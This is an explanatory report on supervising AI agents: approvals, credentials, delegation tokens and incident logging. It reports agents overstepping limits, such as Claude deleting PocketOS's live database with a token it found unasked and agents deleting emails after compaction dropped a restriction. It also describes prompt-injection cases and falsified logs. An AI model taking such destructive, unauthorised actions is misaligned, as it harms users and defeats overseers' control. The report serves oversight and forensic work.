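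People did better in an experiment that described actions in everyday language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. It probably helped that the descriptions named the data, the recipient or the amount of money involved. But because the assistant overstepped so often, participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent rarely does.

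Asking people for approval less often did not make them more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut their prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. They approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. In this group, 148 out-of-bounds actions went ahead, and a human had approved 133 of them. Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

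*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people review finished work. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for short Python tasks, some of which contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

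Few of these failures came from not checking at all:

| What happened in the 43 missed cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

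In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but running the example again would not. Similarly, the ten joke names in the shop engineer's sample were evidence that the rule found test records, but not that it found only test records. Searching the 412 records for anyone with a delivery or a refund would have been a useful check.

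Better displays may not help reviewers catch more of an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In the first, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The samples are small, but the confidence is a concern for investigators. A reviewer's sincere statement that they checked carefully is weak evidence that the check could have found the mistake.

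### Automation complacency, then and now

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the system fails. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

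Studies of AI agents have found much of this too. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents caught no more defects than people who rarely did. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

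Skill in the work helped, with beginners in Python fixing about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%. Most participants did check but checked the wrong thing, so complacency cannot explain all the misses. Only telling reviewers to pay more attention would not fix that part of the problem.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

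Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults, and the study did not measure code quality directly. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents had simply improved. Reviewers may still have learned, correctly, which kinds of changes they could trust.

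### How authority widens without a decision

Clicking "always allow" removes later requests that even a tired reviewer could have refused. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Very few of these rules were narrow: 5% of users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice permits much the same actions. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

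A user who creates a rule allowing an agent to run Python is probably thinking of the harmless script in front of them, but the rule covers every later script, including ones the agent has yet to write. After an incident, investigators can learn from the settings file that the user allowed Python, but not whether the user considered that a script could delete customer records. The file also may not show which request led the user to create the rule.

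Software that learns from past approvals could widen authority in the same way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and interviewees described approving requests because they were in a hurry. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A system that did so would give itself permanent permission based on approvals that people gave in a hurry.

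An agent's authority can also grow without anyone approving the increase. Suppose the shop lets its agent work through the analyst's account. The agent can then do everything the analyst can do, including actions unrelated to its tasks. If the analyst becomes head of finance and gains the right to issue refunds, the agent gains it too. The manager who approved the promotion probably never thought about the agent.

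Temporary access can also outlast its purpose. An engineer might give the agent write access to the database for a weekend, while the shop moves to a new supplier, and plan to remove it on Monday. If the access has no expiry date and the engineer is too busy on Monday to remove it, the agent keeps it. A year later, the records contain a genuine approval for write access, but the move it was meant for ended long ago. An investigator who finds such an approval needs to ask what task it was for and who was supposed to withdraw it.

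### Whether interrupting works better than approving

Anthropic has a reasonable reply to much of this. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, so they may be supervising better instead of giving up. Anthropic argues that a person does not need to approve every action as long as they can intervene "when it matters", and it advises regulators not to require such approval. The planted-command experiment supports half of this argument, since it suggests that approving everything offers little protection.

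The evidence that interrupting an agent provides more oversight than approving each action is weak. Auto-approval is measured as a share of sessions and interruption as a share of turns, so the figures do not establish that the people who stopped approving each action are the ones who interrupt. New users who approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

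Many user interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. These figures don't measure how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm.

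Other studies suggest that people seldom watch agents closely. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely followed an agent as it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and respondents could choose both. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

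That engineer's division is sensible. Interrupting works when a mistake develops slowly and someone can undo it, as when an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it can't stop a single command that finishes before anyone has read it. In the shop, an observer would have had perhaps a few seconds between the sample of ten records and the deletion to spot the bad rule. Experienced users may well supervise programming better by interrupting, although the published data do not show this. For irreversible actions, an approval step at least makes the agent wait.

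### What automated reviewers decide

Because people approve so much, developers have begun to give the job to software. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that sends borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent for final approval. Anthropic says that Claude Code's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit them within the project without review. A second model checks what riskier actions, such as most shell commands, would do and whether the user authorised them. In one of Anthropic's examples, which closely resembles the shop's case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. The reviewer should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

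In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An earlier version did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the action. An investigator can easily misread old approvals in the same way.

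Claude Code's auto mode still leaves some decisions to people. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But people can still make bad decisions when the right cases reach them. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer passed all seven out-of-bounds actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

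When an automated reviewer allows an action, no person has decided on that action. The nearest human decision is the choice to use the reviewer, and the user may not have made it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. For users who never changed the setting, Anthropic decided to stop asking for their approval.

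## How credentials carry authority to an agent

Approval prompts and automated reviewers work on the agent's side of the connection. An outside system enforces only the limits attached to the agent's credential, whatever policy managers have written. When the shop's database received the command to delete 412 customers, it had no information about the prompts or reviewers. It checked that the command came with a valid credential that allowed deletions, and then it deleted the records.

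### From a permission to a check

Suppose the shop's management decides that the agent may read customer records until Friday. The agent needs an identity, which is a name the database can recognise, such as "cleanup-agent". It also needs a credential to prove that a request comes from that identity. The engineer limits the credential's scope, the actions and data it covers, to reading the customer table. The engineer also sets the credential to expire on Friday, and can revoke it sooner if something goes wrong.

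The database checks who sent each request (authentication) and whether the sender has permission to carry it out (authorisation). Neither check covers the reason for the request, so a credential that allows deletions also allows mistaken ones.

Many credentials prove less about identity than their owners assume. A bearer token, for example, works for anyone who holds it. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same point about API keys, the long passwords that programs use to call a service. These keys usually give access to the whole service, last a long time and are often stored unprotected in configuration files. A safer credential is tied to a secret cryptographic key that the agent's software uses to sign each request, so someone who copies only the credential can't use it.

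*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, which makes revocation less important. If a credential lasts ten minutes, the agent loses access within ten minutes after someone stops the renewals. The paper also recommends keeping every credential out of the model's reach. The scaffold can attach the credential after the model has written the request, so a malicious instruction can't make the model reveal it.

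### Whose name appears in the log

An agent can use the login of the person it works for, have its own identity, or share a service key with other programs. This choice determines what the database's log shows after the deletion.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What the log leaves open | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own login | The analyst deleted 412 records | Whether the analyst or the agent did it | Change the analyst's login, which interrupts her work too |
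| The agent's own identity | Cleanup-agent deleted 412 records | Who asked it to, unless the credential also names the user | Revoke the agent's credential |
| A shared service key | The admin account deleted 412 records | Which agent, script or person did it | Replace the key, which stops everything that uses it |

Letting the agent use the analyst's login is the quickest option to set up, and many developers run agents on their own computers this way. NIST warns that it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. Without that evidence, her employer may blame her for something the agent did, or she may blame the agent for something she did.

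The shop's reused account was a shared credential, so an investigator would have to compare the time of the deletion with the agent's transcript, if the shop had kept one. OpenAI's 2026 incident involving Hugging Face also involved a shared credential, in that case for a package server.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, and binding them to the user or system that operates it. The log can then record both the agent and the person operating it.

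### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes delegating authority to agents with the technology behind "log in with" buttons. Part of that technology, OAuth 2.0, lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is, through a service called an OpenID provider.

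The analyst would log in to the provider, register the agent there and then sign a statement that the agent may act for her. This produces three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** identifies the analyst, as in any ordinary login.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can and can't do.
- **The delegation token** authorises this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by a cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint. It should also contain an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it, and it can list limits on what the agent may do.

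The database would check the analyst's signature, the two fingerprints, the expiry and the scope before it ran a command. If somebody attached the delegation token to a different agent, the fingerprint would not match.

A credential's description of an agent can matter as much as the agent's name. In one of the paper's examples, an agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video assessment that it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that the agent did not use all the information. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

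Defining the scope of an agent's authority is harder than proving identity. South and colleagues distinguish the resources an agent may use from the tasks it may perform. They propose that ordinary software enforce the resource limits, because a phrase like "sensitive data" is too vague for a model to enforce reliably. Users could still write the limits in plain language. For example, a user might write that the agent may change the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones. A model would turn this into a formal rule that blocks "financials2023", and the user would check the rule before it takes effect. The paper does not test how often models translate such limits correctly, and users might approve a wrong rule without reading it carefully, as can happen at any approval step.

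In the shop, a formal rule could have confined the agent to the customer table, but confining it to test records would have required somebody to have already marked which records were tests. Authenticated delegation would have left clear evidence that the analyst gave this agent the power to delete customers, but it would not have stopped the agent from deleting the 31 employees' records.

### A chain of two agents

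Agents also pass work to other agents, and an internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020), already covers part of this. It defines how a program trades one token for another at an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it names only the user, so the receiving service can't tell the program from the user. Under delegation, it also names the program, in a field called "act", short for actor.

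Suppose Priya, who runs customer service at the shop, asks a support agent to deal with a complaint about a broken wheel. The support agent works out that the shop owes the customer $80 and hands the job to a refund agent, which calls an outside payment service.

When Priya logs in, the authorisation server issues a token with her as the subject. Its "may_act" field names the support agent as allowed to act for her. The support agent sends Priya's token and its own credential to the server, which issues a new token for contacting the refund agent. The refund agent then makes the same kind of exchange and receives a token for the payment service, valid for one minute.

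| Token | Subject | Actor | Where it is valid | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's | Priya | None | Authorisation server | Reading orders and issuing refunds |
| The support agent's | Priya | Support agent | Refund agent | Issuing refunds |
| The refund agent's | Priya | Refund agent, with the support agent nested inside | Payment service | Issuing refunds |

Leaving out the expiry time, the token that reaches the payment service looks like this:

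```
{
  "sub": "priya@shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the program making the request, and the most deeply nested one acted first. An investigator can therefore trace the route from Priya through the support agent to the refund agent.

Suppose that Priya's software and both agents use the same API key for the payment service, and a refund of $8,000 goes out instead of $80. The log shows only the key, the amount and the time, so an investigator can't tell from it whether Priya typed the wrong amount, one of the agents changed it, or a former contractor used a copy of the key. With the token chain, the investigator would know to read Priya's request and the transcripts of two particular agents, although the chain itself would not show where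 the error came from. The shop could also suspend one agent without stopping every refund.

The standard has gaps that matter after an incident. The authorisation server decides whether to name the actor. If the refund agent sends only the token it received and not its own credential, the result is impersonation, and the new token does not record the refund agent. The payment service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, because the standard treats them as "informational only", so it could not refuse the refund on the grounds that it distrusts the support agent. Cancelling Priya's token does not automatically cancel the tokens that the agents obtained with it, which is a good reason for the one-minute limit.

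Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain across several exchanges. If one server dropped the support agent's name, the payment service would have no standard way to detect the omission.

The scope in this example also allows a refund of any size. Newer payment systems tie permission to a particular transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a payment by signing a mandate that a hash links to the contents of the transaction. If Priya had signed a mandate for $80, a request for $8,000 would not match it.

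### The confused deputy

A credential can also cause harm when nobody steals or misplaces it. A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less, without checking whether they are entitled to what they ask for. Suppose a customer emails the support agent to ask for a refund on order 1182, which belongs to someone else. The customer can't issue refunds, but the agent can. If the agent complies, the payment service receives a valid request from an authorised program.

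Agents are especially prone to this because their instructions and the material they read are both text, so any email or web page can contain something that the model treats as an instruction. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies, reported by Enterprise Security Tech, warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

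One remedy is to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's. If the token named the customer as its subject, the payment service could refuse the refund because that customer has no right to one on another person's order. This check doesn't help if the agent reads the same email while working for Priya, because she is allowed to refund any order and the token correctly names her. A permission limited to the order she was asking about would stop the refund.

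### Where the standards stand

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how to link that action to a human authorisation. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later.

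*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has released a summary of the responses and is still asking for comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

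The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working from drafts. The furthest along is probably the one by Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. It mostly combines existing standards. An IETF working group on software identity adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version.

Other drafts address particular gaps. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to record a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient can read. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is meant to make different types of token describe actors consistently. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines chains of delegation with evidence of the user's consent. An Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless somebody updates it, and *Agent Authorization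 Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) lapsed in August. A company that builds on one of these drafts may have to rebuild later.

Companies can stop giving agents permanent, all-purpose keys before all this is in place. NIST notes that they can already issue narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one service.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When the agent ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked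 it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held the live database. The agent did so in nine seconds, with one command and no confirmation step.

According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and the latest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and began reconstructing the missing three months from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

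Railway recovered all the data, according to the company's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. The delete command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

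Other customers could not count on the same outcome. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on the website.

Crane and Railway disagree about what kinds of token were available. Crane says that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Railway's Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a separate OAuth route that gave outside apps more detailed permissions. Crane's token covered the whole account. The list contradicts Crane's claim that nobody could limit a token to one environment, but it doesn't include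 an ordinary token that could only manage domains, which is what he needed.

Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for its tokens, its backups and the missing confirmation step. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it allowed. He kept it where the agent could read it and relied on backups whose limits Railway had documented, but he does not treat either decision as a mistake in his account. Abdelwahab attributes the deletion to the agent's interpretation of its task, but accepts that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

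Crane also presents the agent's "confession" as evidence. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the model answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its safety rules. But an answer generated after the event can't establish why the model deleted the volume. The original transcript would be better evidence of whether it had made that guess before it sent the command. The safety rule the model quoted bans destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and does not mention storage volumes.

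The token identified PocketOS's account, not the agent, and Railway's API treated the command like one from any other script. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service that uses short-lived tokens, limits them to chosen projects and leaves none on the user's disk. An agent that can search a user's files could still find an older token and call the API directly, as this one did. Abdelwahab's claim that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

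## What has to be recorded for an incident to be explained

Railway's records could link the deletion of PocketOS's data to the company's account. To explain the deletion, an investigator would also need what the agent read and wrote beforehand, and the history of the token it found. These records come from different systems, and someone has to decide to keep each one before an incident happens.

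Two papers list what to record. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues published a table of information that helps identify an incident's causes. It covers the agent's activity logs, system documentation and tool details. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, from September 2026, draws on 23 experts from universities and companies and concentrates on security incidents. Neither paper lists approvals or permission changes separately, but the bicycle shop's investigator would want both.

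### Which question each record answers

| Record | Question it answers | What it could show in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | What standing instructions did the agent have? | Whether anyone had told it to ask before deleting |
| User prompt | What did this user ask for? | The analyst wrote "clean up" and did not define a test record |
| Retrieved content | What else did the agent read, and who wrote it? | Whether a customer's note contained instructions |
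| Reasoning trace | What reasons did the model write down before it acted? | The guess about email addresses |
| Tool calls and results | What exactly did the agent do, and what came back? | The delete command, its search condition and the number 412 |
| Memory reads and writes | What did the agent carry over from earlier runs? | Whether the email rule came from an old note |
| Identities used | Which account did each call run under? | The reused account that could delete any customer |
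| Approvals | Who allowed the action, and what did they see? | Nobody did, because the approval step was off |
| Model and scaffold versions | Which software was running? | Whether a recent update had made the model less likely to ask |
| Permission changes | Who gave the agent this power, when and for what? | The engineer who reused the account to save a day |

A record of a tool call needs to include the call's arguments, the details that determine its effect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that these are missing from the minimum list of fields in the IETF working group's draft, which succeeded the one by Kasselman and colleagues. A log with only those fields could show that an agent sent an email but not to whom. Similarly, the log of an agent that operates a web browser may contain only the positions of its clicks on a page, so an investigator has to work out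 which click was on the "approve" button.

Ezell and colleagues also ask for a record of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. In the shop, a copy of the customer table from before the deletion would show which of the 412 records belonged to employees.

Without these records, investigators may be unable to choose between two quite different explanations. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's requests, or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The email as Copilot received it and the reasoning trace would help to decide between the two, though a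 reasoning trace does not always reflect what drove the action.

The version record should include a log of what changed between versions. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A customer who knows only the model's name has little chance of identifying such a cause, since OpenAI itself had trouble doing so.

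### What the 2026 paper adds

*Beyond Predictable Paths* adds records of memory, because an attack can begin long before it does damage. Suppose someone plants a false note in an agent's memory in March, and the agent acts on it in June. The transcript from June shows the agent reading the note but not where it came from. The paper therefore recommends logging every read and write. If the agent can change its own memory, or the memory has no version numbers, the deployer should save the contents in full.

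The paper's list of what to record also includes the whole chain of delegation, beginning with the person or agent that started the work, and the messages between agents. These records help an investigator distinguish a malicious agent from an honest one that received bad data or a garbled request. The list also includes the authentication tokens used for each call. Logging an identifier or a hash of each token would be safer, because an agent that searches files, as PocketOS's did, could find a working token in the log.

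The third addition is to record both the autonomy that the design allows and the effective autonomy. The paper makes the same distinction for tools, and compares agents to Android apps that request more permissions than they use. Both matter for tracing human decisions, because a configuration shows what somebody allowed, but only the record of a run shows what the agent did with it. If the shop's agent had been able to delete customer records for a year without ever needing to, that would be evidence that somebody had granted the permission carelessly.

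Nobody has tested whether investigators who have all this information reach better conclusions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* does not specify which items should be compulsory, and recording everything on the list would take a company a good deal of engineering. Oddly, the list has no separate entry for approvals, although without a record of them it is hard to establish how much autonomy a system actually had.

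### Keeping the input exactly as the model received it

A deployer can save every message in a conversation and still not know what input the model had when it acted. When a run approaches the model's context window, the limit on how much it can take in at once, the scaffold shortens the history, usually to a summary, in a process called compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's restrictions after its context is compacted. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, they sent a scripted message such as "continue", which prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

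The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that had lost the restriction (37%). When the researchers repeated the restriction after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions.

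An investigator with the full conversation would see that the user had forbidden deletions, and might conclude that the agent had disobeyed. If they also had the compacted input the agent received, they would see that the instruction was missing when the agent acted, and would look at the person who chose or configured the summariser.

Wang and colleagues used an open-weight model for this experiment, but larger commercial models also lose instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what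 to build. Summarizing more often barely affected the task scores of the models with the largest context windows, so a deployer who checked only the finished work might never notice that instructions had been lost.

The losses can build up. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and other coding agents base each summary on the previous one, so a summary can't recover anything an earlier one left out.

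A deployer should save the exact text sent to the model, including every summary, though some of it may be unreadable to the deployer, like the encrypted items in Codex. OpenAI's documentation suggests dropping the items before the latest compaction to keep requests small. A deployer that does this without keeping a separate log will delete the readable history.

Salle and colleagues saved the agent's full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This made little difference to two models' scores on a research task, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A copy that only investigators can open should avoid this side effect, because the agent would never see it.

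### Why a perfect record may not replay

Running the model again on the exact input may produce a different action. Models normally choose each word with some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Hosted models still vary at temperature 0, even though the model then always takes the most probable option and should give the same result every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny difference can change the model's next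 word, and later its tool calls. The shop could not record this cause, because it depends on what the server's other customers were requesting at the same moment.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often a replayed model chooses the same action, without guaranteeing an identical run. It also found that a model replays exactly when it runs locally, handles one request at a time and uses a fixed random seed. But *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) notes that an agent's tools also read data that changes. For example, the shop's agent had deleted the 412 records, so it could not find them again in a replay.

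Investigators can also replay a run by using the model's recorded responses instead of calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) does this by matching each request to a recorded one and returning the saved answer. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what a guaranteed replay requires. The code and settings must stay the same, the software around the model must behave predictably, and the record must contain every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay must also check that each request matches the original before returning a saved answer.

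Playback shows how the run unfolded, but it is no evidence that the model would do the same again, because playback doesn't run the model. Playback is more useful for testing fixes. Chawla and Koul replay part of a recorded run and execute the rest with new code. The shop could use this method to check whether a new approval step would have stopped the recorded delete command.

A replay can also match the visible results of a run without restoring everything needed to continue it. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes matching a run's printed output from matching its database changes and from restoring the hidden state that later steps need. A replay of the shop's run might print the same messages and delete the same rows but lack a valid login, so an investigator could not continue the run from there.

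### What a hash chain proves

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the incident. That someone might be an embarrassed engineer, an attacker or the agent itself, if it can write to the log file. A hash chain makes edits visible. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash, the kind of fingerprint that delegation tokens use, and a hash function H calculates it from the entry and the hash before it:

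**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)**

The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. Suppose the shop's log has three entries, and someone later changes 412 to 381 to hide the 31 employees. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| | Original entry | Stored hash | Entry after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst asks for a clean-up | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent deletes 412 customers | a94d | Agent deletes 381 customers | 05b2 |
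| 3 | Agent ends the run | e637 | Unchanged | 1f88 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash. If the forger replaces that hash with 05b2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its hash depends on entry 2's. If the forger replaces both hashes, the chain verifies again, and the auditor can detect the edit only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, e637, that the forger could not reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends storing that copy in an outside system that nobody can overwrite. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that the operator runs alone does not "remove the operator from the trust model".

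A hash chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding tool aider, then made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

A chain also doesn't prove that the software recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Omissions also happen without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found omissions caused by multiple calls or invalid arguments in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected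 calls never ran, but an investigator would want to know what the agent had tried to do.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been changed. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 logs, and three people read each one. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

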